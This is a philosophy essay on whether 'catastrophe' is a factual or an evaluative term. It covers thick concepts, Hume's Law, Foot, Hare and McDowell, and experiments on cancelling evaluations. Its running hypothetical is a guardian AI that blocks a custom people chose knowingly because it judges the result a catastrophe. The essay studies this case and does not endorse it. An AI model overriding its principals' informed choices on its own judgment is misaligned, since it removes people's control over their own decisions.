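# Is "catastrophe" a factual or an evaluative term in judgments about AI risk?

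## What does it mean to call "catastrophe" descriptive or evaluative?

Philosophers distinguish descriptive claims, which state how things are, were or will be, from evaluative claims, which say or imply that something is good or bad. The word "catastrophe" is hard to classify because calling a flood a catastrophe conveys both that it did a great deal of damage and that it was terrible. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson lists how to define catastrophe, and how to distinguish catastrophic outcomes from lesser ones, among the philosophical questions that such risks raise. When people consider giving an artificial intelligence (AI) the job of preventing catastrophes, it matters in practice whether identifying one is more a factual judgment or an evaluative one.

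### The shrinking population

Suppose that people everywhere, fully informed about the consequences, adopt a custom under which each generation is half the size of the last. Nobody dies early. With 30-year generations, the population falls from 8 billion to about 80 million in 200 years, roughly the population of Germany today. Suppose also that a very capable guardian AI has the task of protecting humanity and the power to block human choices. It forecasts all of this correctly, calls the result a catastrophe, and blocks the custom. Blocking a choice that people have made is an override.

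Nobody in the story disputes the arithmetic, since the people who adopted the custom expected the same 80 million. When the AI called the outcome a catastrophe, it may have been giving a short name to a fall of 99 per cent, condemning the fall, or doing both. A demographer could check a claim about the size of the fall. It is much less clear who could check a condemnation, or whether the people who chose the custom have some special standing to reject it.

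### The basic terms

A predicate is an expression that is true or false of things, such as "has more than a million inhabitants". Its extension is the set of things it is true of. For example, the extension of "prime number below ten" is 2, 3, 5 and 7. "Catastrophe" is a predicate in the AI's claim, and much of the philosophical dispute is about what determines its extension. Facts about numbers, speed and deaths might determine it alone, or judgments about what matters might also play a part.

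A descriptive claim uses only non-evaluative terms. "A million people died" is descriptive, however strongly its hearers react, while "Their deaths were a terrible loss" is evaluative. The distinction is hard to define without relying on examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a neutral account may be little more than a long list of words that people generally place on the "is" side of the contrast between "is" and "ought" ("square", "gold", "unequal in income"), with everything else counting as evaluative. The border may also be vague, and "honest" might fall on it.

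Claims about what people value are descriptive too. The University of Hong Kong's *Facts and moral values* gives the example of a survey which concluded that many young people in Hong Kong see nothing wrong with corruption. That conclusion describes a moral belief without evaluating it. Similarly, "most people 200 years from now will regard the custom as a catastrophe" is a forecast about opinion that a poll could one day confirm.

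Evaluative concepts differ in how much they describe. "Bad" is a thin concept because calling an act bad tells us almost nothing about what happened. "Cruel" is a thick concept because it condemns an act and also partly describes it. An act that is bad only because it wastes money, for example, is not cruel. The label "thick" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. He calls such concepts "world-guided", because how someone has behaved determines whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because when they apply, someone often has a reason to act.

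"Catastrophe" looks like a thick concept. It has descriptive content, since a harm as minor as a stubbed toe doesn't qualify, and evaluative content, since an approaching catastrophe is normally a reason to change course. The most similar concepts in the literature are probably "risk" and "safety". A research project summarised by CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, concluded that both are thick concepts and that their evaluative aspects do not threaten the objective dimensions of risk. Thickness may come in degrees, however. In *Thickness and Theory* (2003), T. M. Scanlon takes up Samuel Scheffler's observation that general ethical theories also use concepts with plenty of empirical content, such as well-being and consent. "Catastrophe" is arguably thinner than "cruel", because wars, bank failures and crop diseases can all be catastrophes, so a hearer learns rather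 little from the word alone about what has happened.

### Is and ought, fact and value, true and false

When people ask whether a judgment is "factual", they tend to conflate three issues, which concern inference, what the world contains, and whether evaluative claims can be true.

The issue about inference goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morals move from "is" and "is not" to "ought" and "ought not" without notice, and never explain how the second could follow from the first. Later philosophers drew from this a thesis called Hume's Law, that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Philosophers dispute whether Hume meant anything so general. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*,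 he was describing how people first acquire ideas of virtue and vice, which takes feeling as well as reasoning, and once they have those ideas they may well infer moral conclusions from facts. If the thesis is right, whether or not Hume held it, "8 billion people will become 80 million" does not entail that anything bad will happen unless someone adds a premise such as "a fall on that scale is bad".

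Thick words, which both describe and evaluate, challenge the thesis. In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must, to be consistent, accept that the act is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts the size of the population fall must accept that it is a catastrophe, and therefore bad. The usual reply is that this reasoning would also lead from "overt sexual display" to "lewd" and then to "bad in a certain way", yet people accept the description and reject the condemnation without contradicting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply may not settle the matter, because a word can apply even when someone refuses to use it. A prune is still a prune to a diner who will only call it a "dried plum". Defenders of the shrinking population likewise accept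 every figure but won't call the fall a catastrophe, and it remains open whether they are avoiding a word that applies or correctly denying that it does.

Williams thought the one clear truth in the gap between "is" and "ought" was about practical reasoning. A person cannot deduce what they should do, all things considered, from the considerations that support it, even if these include everything they want. They must still determine what is most important on this occasion. Similarly, the guardian AI cannot deduce "I should block it" from "the custom will lead to a catastrophe" alone, even if that claim is true and evaluative.

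The distinction between facts and values, when philosophers mean it as a claim about reality, is separate from the gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that readers who examined a wilful murder from every side would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until they looked within themselves and found a sentiment of disapproval. That argument is about where vice is located, and a person could reject it while still holding that no list of descriptive premises entails a moral conclusion. Julian Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995), in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, argue that long familiarity has blurred the two ideas. In one of their examples, taken from Saul Kripke, someone who means addition by "plus" ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. That "ought" does not follow from facts about what the person will answer, since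 people make slips. The example illustrates the gap between "is" and "ought" without involving the division between facts and values.

Cognitivists hold that evaluative claims express beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that the main function of these claims is to express or induce attitudes such as approval and desire, which cannot be true or false. Hume's Law, which says that values cannot be derived from descriptions alone, does not decide between the two views, because a failure to derive values from descriptions would not show that there are no truths about value. Conclusions about rainfall do not follow from premises only about prices, but rainfall is still a matter of fact.

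For this reason, it is a mistake to define "evaluative" as "not factual". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes a strong distinction, on which evaluations cannot state facts, and a weak one, on which descriptive terms are just non-evaluative terms and evaluations may or may not state facts. The weak distinction is the right one for "catastrophe", because the strong one would rule out in advance that the guardian AI's claim could be both evaluative and correct. The strong distinction is also awkward for ordinary words such as "murder", which seems to condemn a killing as well as describe it. A. J. Ayer, an early non-cognitivist, treated thick terms as purely evaluative and non-factual. If that view covered "murder", there would be no fact about whether a defendant had committed murder. Most non-cognitivists have instead held that such words have both a descriptive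 part and an evaluative part.

"Evaluative" also does not mean "subjective", in the sense of merely recording the speaker's tastes. Williams points out that "I simply don't like staying at good hotels" makes sense, which it could not if "good hotel" meant "hotel I like". People who have learned a thick concept can also apply it wrongly and correct one another. Williams held that this is enough to refute the simplest oppositions of fact and value, but it is doubtful how much more it shows. Scanlon replies that if people need an evaluative outlook to apply a concept, the objectivity of their judgments depends on the objectivity of that outlook. Two observers who both care about how many people will live in the future could agree on which outcomes are catastrophes and correct each other's mistakes. But their agreement would not show that a third observer, who thinks that only suffering matters,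 was wrong to see no catastrophe in 80 million contented people.

### The simple picture of error

If the guardian AI was wrong to block the custom, it made either a forecast error or a valuation error, according to the simplest account of wrongful overrides. A forecast error is a mistake about what will happen. The AI would have made one if it had predicted a population of 80 million when births were in fact going to recover and hold the population at 4 billion. A valuation error is a mistake about how good or bad a correctly described outcome is.

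Hume gave an early version of this division in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argued that we first use reason to establish the facts, including an action's consequences. Only when every circumstance is known do we feel approval or blame, and reason then has no further role. Hume therefore distinguished a mistake of fact from a mistake of right. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father. Nero knew all the relevant facts when he killed his mother, Agrippina, but revenge, fear or self-interest outweighed his sense of duty and humanity. An AI with a bad forecast resembles Oedipus, while one with a perfect forecast but bad values resembles Nero.

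There is a difficulty in calling the second kind an error at all. In the *Treatise* Hume described a man who takes a disagreeable fruit for a delicious one and then chooses the wrong means of reaching it. These are two errors, he wrote, "nor is there any third one" that could enter into reasoning about action, and both of them are mistakes of fact. He also held that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger does not offend against reason. So a valuation can be mistaken only by some standard other than reason alone, whether that is a truth about value, the considered values of the people whom the AI protects, or the shared human sentiments to which Hume himself appealed. (Hume may have thought that moral judgments can be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions, to say that a judgment is not a product of reason alone is not to say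 that it is neither true nor false.)

With some such standard in place, engineers can use the picture to decide whether to repair the AI's model of the world or its values. But the picture divides the judgment "this outcome is a catastrophe" into a forecast and a valuation, which leaves no obvious place for a classification error. In the case of the shrinking population, the forecast was correct, so the picture implies that if the override was wrong, the AI's values were at fault. Yet the AI also had to decide that a slow, voluntary decline that kills no one counts as a catastrophe at all, and the mistake could have been there.

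### Three possible answers about the word

Whether the simple picture survives depends partly on what sort of word "catastrophe" is.

"Catastrophe" might be purely descriptive, meaning something like "event that greatly reduces a population or destroys much of what people have built". Saying "it was a catastrophe, and a good thing too" would then be startling but consistent. Once someone had set thresholds for "greatly" and "much", the guardian AI's claim would be as checkable as its forecast. But the claim alone would not justify blocking the custom, because the argument would also need the premise that such events are bad.

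Or the word might describe an event and also carry an evaluation that speakers can detach. R. M. Hare analysed thick words this way, as a description with a prescription attached. The description alone determines which events the word applies to, so in principle a neutral word could pick out the same events without condemning them. Philosophers who accept a detachable evaluation disagree about whether it belongs to the word's conventional meaning or whether speakers merely tend to use the word to evaluate, in which case its meaning is descriptive. The two-error picture fits Hare's analysis best, because an observer could check the neutral part of the AI's claim against the world and argue about the attitude separately.

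Finally, description and evaluation may be inseparable in "catastrophe", as Williams believed they are in many thick concepts. People apply such a concept to new cases by grasping its evaluative point, and there may be no neutral word that covers the same cases. An outsider can learn to predict how others will use the concept without sharing their values, but only by imagining what it is like to hold them. If "catastrophe" works like this, the population figures could be complete and correct without settling whether the decline belongs with famines and plagues. The guardian AI would also have to understand what makes famines and plagues terrible, and judge whether the same is true of a world whose population fell to 80 million because people chose to have fewer children.

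## How do people use the word "catastrophe"?

When someone calls a flood a catastrophe, listeners gather that the speaker thinks the flood was bad. Badness might be part of the word's meaning, as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". Or listeners might infer the speaker's view from how people typically use the word, as they infer from "I ate some of the cookies" that a few are left. If badness is part of the meaning, the guardian AI's claim about the shrinking population is false unless the decline is bad. If listeners only infer the evaluation from typical use, the claim could be true even if the decline isn't bad.

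### The cancellability test

A common way to tell meaning from suggestion is to check whether the speaker can take the extra message back without contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice called suggestions like the one about the cookies conversational implicatures, and observed that speakers can cancel them. Someone can say "I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them," whereas "he's a bachelor, but he's married" is a contradiction. We can test a thick word by asking whether "it was cruel, but not bad in any way" sounds more like the remark about cookies or the one about the bachelor.

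Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, showed sentences of this sort to native English speakers online. They recruited 868 people and kept the 779 who passed a short training on what a contradiction is. Some participants read sentences with six negative adjectives (such as "cruel", "rude" and "cowardly") or six positive ones (such as "honest", "friendly" and "courageous"). A typical sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Other participants read control sentences, in which the speaker took back either an implicature or something that follows from a word's meaning, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture. Everyone rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

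| What the speaker took back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| An implicature that arises in most situations | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word | 5.98 (behaviour), 6.22 (character) |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word | 7.29 (behaviour), 7.21 (character) |
| Something the word's meaning entails | 7.33 |

Taken together, the thick words scored slightly but significantly below the entailments and far above the implicatures. Strictly, that fits neither theory, though it is much closer to the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. The negative words alone did not differ significantly from the entailments. "Cruel", applied to behaviour, averaged 8.05, about the same as "widow" at 8.14.

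These ratings count mainly against the theory that the evaluation is a conversational implicature. A word might instead carry an evaluation by convention without the speaker asserting it, in the way that "but" signals a contrast, or the speaker might presuppose the evaluation. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that both kinds of content can be hard to cancel, so the ratings do not rule out either possibility.

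### Why negative words resist neutral use

The gap between positive and negative words was a new finding, and later work has supported it. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, also found it for thin words such as "good". This is odd, because "good" seems to have no content left once its positive evaluation is removed.

One possible explanation was that participants heard the positive words as criticism. Someone who calls a colleague "honest" and then denies paying a compliment may mean that the colleague is too honest. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, therefore had their imaginary speaker deny saying anything positive or negative, and add that the word was meant "in a fully neutral way". They gave 700 people one such sentence each. Negative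 thick words still scored well above 5, the midpoint of the scale. Positive thick words averaged 4.90, but most of the answers were at the two ends of the scale, so some participants apparently heard a flat contradiction and others heard nothing wrong.

They suggest this is because we expect a certain minimum of decency from one another. Someone can say "she was honest" just to report that she met that minimum, without praising her. We don't expect a minimum of cruelty, so "she was cruel" has no comparable neutral use.

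A negative evaluation is not always a moral one. *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 people that measured how contradictory certain statements sounded. When a speaker called a policy or a person's behaviour "unfair", "disrespectful" or "offensive" but denied that it was morally wrong, the mean contradiction rating was 3.81. When the speaker instead denied saying anything negative, the mean was 6.94. "Discriminatory" scored about 6 with both denials. "Catastrophe" presumably resembles "unfair" here, since an earthquake can be a catastrophe without anyone having done wrong. If so, the guardian AI could call the decline a catastrophe without accusing the people who chose it of acting immorally.

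A negative evaluation also doesn't automatically tell anyone what to do. In *Does Evaluative Language Provide Reasons to Act?*, Willemsen and Martens first confirmed that people expect a decision-maker to count "this would be cruel" against an option. They then tested sentences in which a speaker calls someone's act cruel, or applies another evaluative word to it, but denies saying that the person should have acted differently. The average contradiction rating was 3.80, close to the rating for implicatures (3.66) and far below the one for entailments (8.01). By analogy, "the custom will end in catastrophe, but I'm not saying that anyone should block it" should sound coherent, even if "catastrophe" is entirely evaluative.

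### Sorting adjectives with "truly" and "really"

Experiments like these start from words that philosophers already regard as thick. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) wanted to identify evaluative words without relying on intuition. Sentiment dictionaries, which score words by how positive or negative they are, do not do this. One gives "sunny" and "honest" the same score of +0.76, yet calling a day sunny does not express approval of it in the way that calling a person honest does. Words like "sunny" and "broken" are value-associated, meaning that they have pleasant or unpleasant associations but are not normally used to express approval or disapproval.

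Their idea was that "truly" and "really" tend to intensify evaluations, so that "truly honest" sounds natural and "truly sunny" less so. They took 45 adjectives, which they had classed in advance as thin, thick, value-associated or descriptive, and counted how often each one follows "truly" and "really" in a large collection of American English. For each adjective *x*, let *T(x)* be the share of its occurrences that follow "truly" and *R(x)* the share that follow "really". Its score is then

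eval(*x*) = ½ × [ *T(x)* / average *T* + *R(x)* / average *R* ],

where the averages run over all 45 adjectives. "Awful", for instance, follows "truly" 5.97 times per thousand uses, about seven times the average, and "really" 12.16 times per thousand, a little over twice the average. Its score is therefore 4.66, the highest of all.

Thin adjectives averaged 2.31, thick non-moral ones such as "boring" 1.75, and thick moral ones 0.99. The value-associated and descriptive groups averaged 0.25 and 0.22. "Very", used as a check, showed no such pattern. A statistical model using only the score classified adjectives as evaluative or non-evaluative with 90.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.8 per cent for always guessing the larger group. The method was much less accurate at finer distinctions, and it misclassified most thin adjectives as thick non-moral ones.

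One of the model's four mistakes was to class "cruel" as non-evaluative, although it had the highest contradiction rating of any thick word in Willemsen and Reuter's experiment. The model also gave "lewd", a standard example in the philosophical literature, only an 8 per cent chance of being evaluative. How often people intensify a word is evidently a rough guide to whether its meaning contains an evaluation.

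### Where "catastrophe" would probably fall

Neither "catastrophic" nor "disastrous" is among Willemsen and Reuter's twelve adjectives, the 45 adjectives in the corpus study, or the word lists in the experiments on neutral use, discrimination and reasons for action. The closest words tested are "awful" and "terrible", which appear as thin terms in the corpus study and the neutral-use experiment. Any conclusion about "catastrophe" from these studies is therefore an inference from other words.

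Presumably, the negative evaluation in "catastrophe" would be about as hard to cancel as that in other negative words. "The flood was a catastrophe, but by that I am not saying anything negative about it" sounds contradictory. "The flood was a catastrophe, but it was for the best" does not, because the speaker weighs the badness against something else without denying it. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Disasters*, the introduction to a volume on the ethics of disasters, gives the example of the 1931 earthquake in Napier, New Zealand, after which the town was rebuilt in an Art Deco style that tourists still enjoy. Someone who was glad of the architecture could still call the earthquake a catastrophe. So if the word's meaning contains a verdict, it is probably that the event was very bad in some important way, not that the world would have been better without it.

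These results may not carry over to "catastrophe", because nearly all the tested sentences were about people's character or conduct, and "catastrophe" usually applies to events. Willemsen and Reuter suggest that participants may resist the retraction of a negative word partly because such words damage reputations. Events have no reputations, so if that explanation is right, the evaluation in "catastrophe" might be easier to cancel than the one in "cruel". The explanation based on expectations suggests the opposite, since we expect cities to stay standing much as we expect our neighbours to be decent. On balance I expect "catastrophe" to behave more like "cruel" than like "honest", but an experiment could easily show otherwise.

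The corpus method would help less, even if someone extended it to "catastrophic". Reuter and colleagues note that "truly" sometimes raises a standard without evaluating anything, so a "truly rich" person is a billionaire, not just a millionaire. Likewise, "truly catastrophic" might only mean "on an enormous scale".

### Väyrynen's case that the evaluation comes from use

The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen holds that the evaluations we associate with thick words are not part of their meaning. Much of his evidence comes from words that some speakers find objectionable, and *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (Väyrynen 2009) began to set it out. The usual example is again "lewd". People who see nothing wrong with open sexual display will not call a cabaret show lewd. If "lewd" meant "sexually explicit and bad for that reason", they should be happy to say that the show is *not* lewd, since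 they don't think it is bad. But they tend to avoid saying that too, because it seems to concede that explicit shows can be bad for being explicit. For the same reason, they are uncomfortable with "Is the show lewd?" and "if the show is lewd, the newspapers will complain".

The evaluation in "lewd" seems to survive negation, questions and conditionals. Ordinary parts of a word's meaning do not. For example, neither "He isn't a bachelor" nor "Is he a bachelor?" conveys that he is unmarried. Väyrynen therefore concludes that the evaluation is not part of what the sentence asserts. According to Willemsen and Reuter, he treats it as an implicature that arises across a wide range of contexts. Willemsen and Reuter's ratings are hard to reconcile with that view, at least for words like "cruel". However, they deliberately left out words with contested evaluations, such as those about sexual morality,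 which provide his best evidence.

Brent Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* (2013) defends the view that thick concepts entail evaluations and argues that objectionable words don't threaten it. Matti Eklund has also questioned how much the data on denials can establish. A defender of the entailment view can distinguish two evaluations. "The show is lewd" means that this show is bad in a certain way, and negating the sentence removes that claim. "The show isn't lewd" still conveys a more general message, that explicit shows are bad, but listeners could infer that from the speaker's choice of word. People also avoid saying many things that are true, so their reluctance to say "the show isn't lewd" doesn't prove that the sentence is false.

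"Catastrophe" gives different results. People who favour the shrinking population can comfortably say "the decline is not a catastrophe", ask whether it is one, and agree that if it is, the AI will block it. None of this seems to concede that large declines are bad. The denial appears to reject the evaluation itself, as we should expect if the evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

They might instead be rejecting part of the description, since the decline is slow and nobody dies early. Suppose, then, that the destruction is sudden and deadly: a fungus kills ten million locusts overnight, just before they reach a region's crops. The farmers would deny that this was a catastrophe, except perhaps for the locusts. The scale and speed of the deaths do not seem to be enough for the word to apply, apparently because nothing of value was lost. A sceptic could answer that "catastrophe" describes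 only large losses to human beings, which would exclude the locusts without any evaluation. The next section is about whether some such description could match the word in every case.

### Catastrophes that nobody minds

Some technical uses of the word are not evaluative. Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that René Thom developed in the 1960s, studies how a smooth change in conditions can make a system jump from one stable state to another. Mathematicians call the jump a catastrophe whether or not its effects are bad. A harmless example is a light switch that snaps on under slowly increasing pressure. A famine that worsens steadily for ten years need not involve a catastrophe in this sense, despite the harm it does.

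The mathematical sense of "catastrophe" is separate from the ordinary one, like the two senses of "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank". One sign is that a speaker can say "that was a catastrophe in Thom's sense, but it wasn't a catastrophe" without contradiction. The fact that the mathematical sense is purely descriptive is therefore little evidence that the ordinary sense is too.

"Catastrophic forgetting" is less clear-cut. It is the tendency of a neural network, a kind of AI system that learns from examples, to lose an old ability when it trains on a new task. The name makes sense for researchers who wanted the network to keep the old ability. But an engineer who wanted to erase that ability could say, without contradiction, that catastrophic forgetting was useful. The phrase seems to have started as an evaluation and become a label for severe loss of performance.

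A neutral word can also become evaluative. Willemsen, Degn and colleagues traced "discrimination" through two centuries of American writing. In 1846 a reviewer praised an author for summing up a preacher's qualities "with nice discrimination". From the 1860s, writers who disapproved of discrimination often called it "unjust" or "unfair". By the 1930s those adjectives were becoming less common, which the researchers attribute to the noun having come to express disapproval by itself. "Catastrophe" also once had a more neutral use, as a term for the turn of events that resolves a play. In *King Lear*, Edmund compares his brother's well-timed entrance to "the catastrophe of the old comedy". As with "discrimination", the older neutral sense does not make the modern word neutral.

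Experts can also define the word in a new way for their own purposes. *Conceptualizations of Disasters in Philosophy* (Sandin 2018) describes a scale that Kenneth Kipnis devised for medical emergencies. At the first level, a surge of patients or a shortage of staff forces a hospital to send people elsewhere. In a "disaster", patients' needs exceed what the region can provide, and doctors must decide whom to treat first. In a "catastrophe", a previously functional healthcare institution collapses. Above that are "mega-pandemics", which call for measures such as large-scale isolation. An official could apply most of this scale without deciding how bad anything was, although "functional" and "needs" are somewhat evaluative.

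### How philosophers define "disaster"

Philosophers have written little about how to define "disaster", and even less about "catastrophe". Sandin finds that they, like everyone else, have tended to define "disaster" in ways that suit their own purposes. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, whom they often cite, thought that researchers needed a more exact shared concept but that lawyers and relief organisations would always need different ones. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Disasters* points out that a community's access to international aid may depend on whether its situation fits a definition of disaster.

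Naomi Zack defines a disaster as something that kills or harms many people, or badly disrupts their everyday lives. She adds that disasters cause surprise and shock, and that the people affected do not want them. She also thinks that calling something a disaster signals that it deserves urgent attention and corrective action. Sandin complains that it is unclear which of these features define a disaster and which are merely typical. If a disaster must be unwanted by the people it affects, then the shrinking population is not one, provided everyone knowingly accepts the custom that causes it and still accepts it as it takes effect. If disasters are only typically unwanted, the guardian AI could still argue that the decline is a disaster because it is steep enough to severely disrupt people's lives.

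Paul Voice defines a disaster as something that destroys or disables the institutions people need for moral agency and effective citizenship. His definition doesn't depend on what people want. A disaster need not be sudden, injure anyone or damage property, and he counts the slow erosion of dignity and citizenship in Zimbabwe as one. Sandin finds it hard to picture a non-violent disaster of this kind, and suggests that a breakdown of communications would more naturally be called a crisis. Under Voice's definition, though, even a slow, voluntary decline in population could qualify if it left too few people to run courts, schools and elections. Eighty million people would probably be enough to run them, since Germany does so with about that many.

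## Can its descriptive part be separated from its evaluative part?

Separability is the view that a thick concept's description and its evaluation are distinct parts that can in principle be separated. Philosophers have mostly argued about it using words for conduct, such as "rude" and "cruel", but their arguments apply fairly well to "catastrophe" too. Zack defines a disaster partly by the harm it does, and Voice by the loss of institutions that people need. If plain facts settle what counts as harm or as a need, definitions like these could let a demographer apply "catastrophe" without making a value judgment. Otherwise, they only move the evaluation from "catastrophe" to "harm" or "need".

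### Foot on rudeness, harm and injury

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that any moral argument could break down, because each person decides which facts count for or against a verdict. On Hare's account, someone who calls an act wrong because it is stealing relies on the principle that stealing is wrong, and an opponent can deny that principle. Foot (1958) replied in *Moral Arguments* that people have no such freedom with "rude". She held that anyone who admits that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also call it rude.

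Suppose a man rejects the usual test and says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door. Foot compares this to saying "I am sitting on a pile of hay" and giving as evidence that the thing one is sitting on has four wooden legs and a hard back. The speaker is only uttering the words. He could not even behave exactly as if slow walking were rude. He could not apologise for it, for example, because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody.

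Foot left one way to avoid her inference, which is to reject the whole practice of judging manners and refuse to discuss what is rude. Her remark about prunes, which later writers borrowed to defend the inference, actually contrasts this refusal with that of someone who will only say "dried plum" and so rejects a label rather than a concept. But a person who accepts the question "Is this rude?" has to accept the same evidence as everyone else. By analogy, defenders of the shrinking population could refuse to sort outcomes into catastrophes and non-catastrophes. If they answer that the decline is *not* a catastrophe, however, they have accepted the question and owe some account of what would be one.

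Foot argues that people cannot decide for themselves what counts as harm. She imagines a man who says that torture is permissible, and asks how he would respond when told that it harms its victims. He might say that pain is good for people in the long run, but then he has to show the benefit, and he cannot choose what counts as one. If he says that he counts only harm to himself, he is no longer discussing morality.

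In "Moral Beliefs" (1959) Foot made a similar argument about physical injury, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) sets out. An injury impairs the working of some part of the body or causes lasting pain. Everyone has a reason to avoid injury, because people need working limbs to do whatever they want to do. Someone might accept an injury for the sake of a gain, but would rather have the gain without it. So a doctor who finds by ordinary examination that a hand is injured has found something bad about its condition. The same reasoning seems to cover "dangerous". If a staircase is dangerous because it is likely to injure people, an engineer can establish that it is dangerous, and the finding is a warning even if nobody adds a separate attitude to it.

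Many catastrophes fit this model. An earthquake that destroys a city's hospitals, homes and water supply deprives people of things they need for almost any purpose. The shrinking population fits much less well, because a world of 80 million might still provide everything people need.

Hare answered Foot with an inference of the same form. A bigot infers an ethnic slur from "he was born in Germany", and then infers from the slur that the man deserves contempt. But accepting a fact about someone's birthplace doesn't commit anyone to contempt. The argument from "lewd" described earlier is a later version of this one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare explained that the slur attaches an attitude to a neutral description, and that people who reject the attitude can say "German" instead. He conceded that English rarely has a neutral equivalent for a word like "rude", but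 he thought speakers could create one by putting the word in scare quotes or using a certain tone of voice.

Hare also denied that facts about harm could limit what people value. Worthy (1971), in *Understanding Moral Judgment*, quotes him as holding that it is logically possible to want anything, as long as it is described neutrally. Hare's "fanatic" holds an ideal even when it conflicts with his own interests. If he thinks that everyone with brown eyes should be shot, and sincerely includes himself if his own eyes turn out to be brown, Hare would consider him very strange but not inconsistent. Worthy objects that the fanatic would have to say more before anyone could understand this as a moral claim.

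That dispute matters less than it might seem in the case of the shrinking population. People who welcome the decline can point to cheaper land, cleaner rivers and more room for other species, so they don't need to be fanatics in Hare's sense. Their opponents can point to empty cities and dying languages. Both sides connect their verdicts with recognisable benefits and harms, as Foot required, and they still disagree. Her argument shows at most that only some things can count as evidence for a verdict, not that such evidence always settles it.

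### McDowell's outsider

Hare's reply assumes that some neutral description, whether or not anyone has a word for it, covers exactly the cases that the thick word covers. In 1981 John McDowell argued against this assumption. His anti-disentangling argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, has two premises:

1. If a thick concept consists of a neutral description with the same extension, plus an evaluation, then a person could master the extension without understanding the evaluation.
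2. Nobody could master the extension without understanding the evaluation.

The concept therefore does not consist of a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Mastering a word's extension involves applying the word correctly to new cases and noticing one's own mistakes, not just memorising a list of examples.

McDowell supported premise 2 by imagining a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to predict which actions its members will admire. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) quotes a passage in which he says that an outsider could predict the word's use without *sharing* the community's admiration, but would have difficulty without at least starting to try to make sense of it. Williams, who adopted the argument, likewise required only that an anthropologist grasp the point of a concept in imagination. He agreed with earlier critics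 that there is no reason to expect that a descriptive equivalent will always exist.

Suppose an outsider studies a thousand past events, knowing the death toll, cost and duration of each and whether people called it a catastrophe. The outsider then has to classify two new events. A fire destroys the only copies of a people's ancient literature but hurts nobody, and a vaccination campaign wipes out the smallpox virus everywhere outside a few laboratories. By death toll, cost and duration, the fire is small, while the campaign destroys almost an entire kind of organism. Someone who understood why people mourn lost books but not viruses would classify both correctly.

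Hilary Putnam argued that the descriptive part of "cruel" cannot simply be "causing deep suffering". Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused deep suffering, he argued, but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a talented young person to keep them from fulfilling that talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. A death toll fails as a test for "catastrophe" in the same two ways. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and nobody calls the year a catastrophe for that reason, while the fire in the library would be a catastrophe without killing anyone.

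A more general thesis, called shapelessness, would explain why such definitions fail. It holds that the things an evaluative word applies to have nothing non-evaluative in common that sets them apart from everything else. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned from the word's meaning, but shapelessness implies that nobody will make a comparable discovery about cruelty. Margaret Little, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, gives examples of cruelty as different as kicking a dog, teasing someone sensitive and leaving a person off the guest list for a party. She argues that nobody can say what unites them, or why a painful spinal tap isn't cruel, without using the concept of cruelty.

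However, Väyrynen points out that descriptive words can have the same problem. There may be no way to say what the pains of all creatures that can feel have in common, except that they are pains. "Painful" is also hard to reduce to a formula, because it depends on both intensity and duration, which people combine differently in different contexts. "Catastrophic" similarly seems to combine deaths, speed, cost and the chance of recovery. So the lack of a formula for "catastrophe" would not prove that the word is evaluative. The way people argue about the weights does suggest that it is, because when they disagree over whether a million lost homes outweigh a thousand deaths, they usually argue about which is worse.

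### How separabilists answer

Hare rejected premise 2. He thought an outsider could notice similarities between old cases and new ones, and use them to infer whether the word applies. McDowell's followers answer that the relevant similarities are themselves evaluative. The disagreement is therefore about shapelessness, which its defenders say explains why the outsider would fail. Neither side can settle the disagreement by appealing to the outsider, because Hare did not think the outsider would fail.

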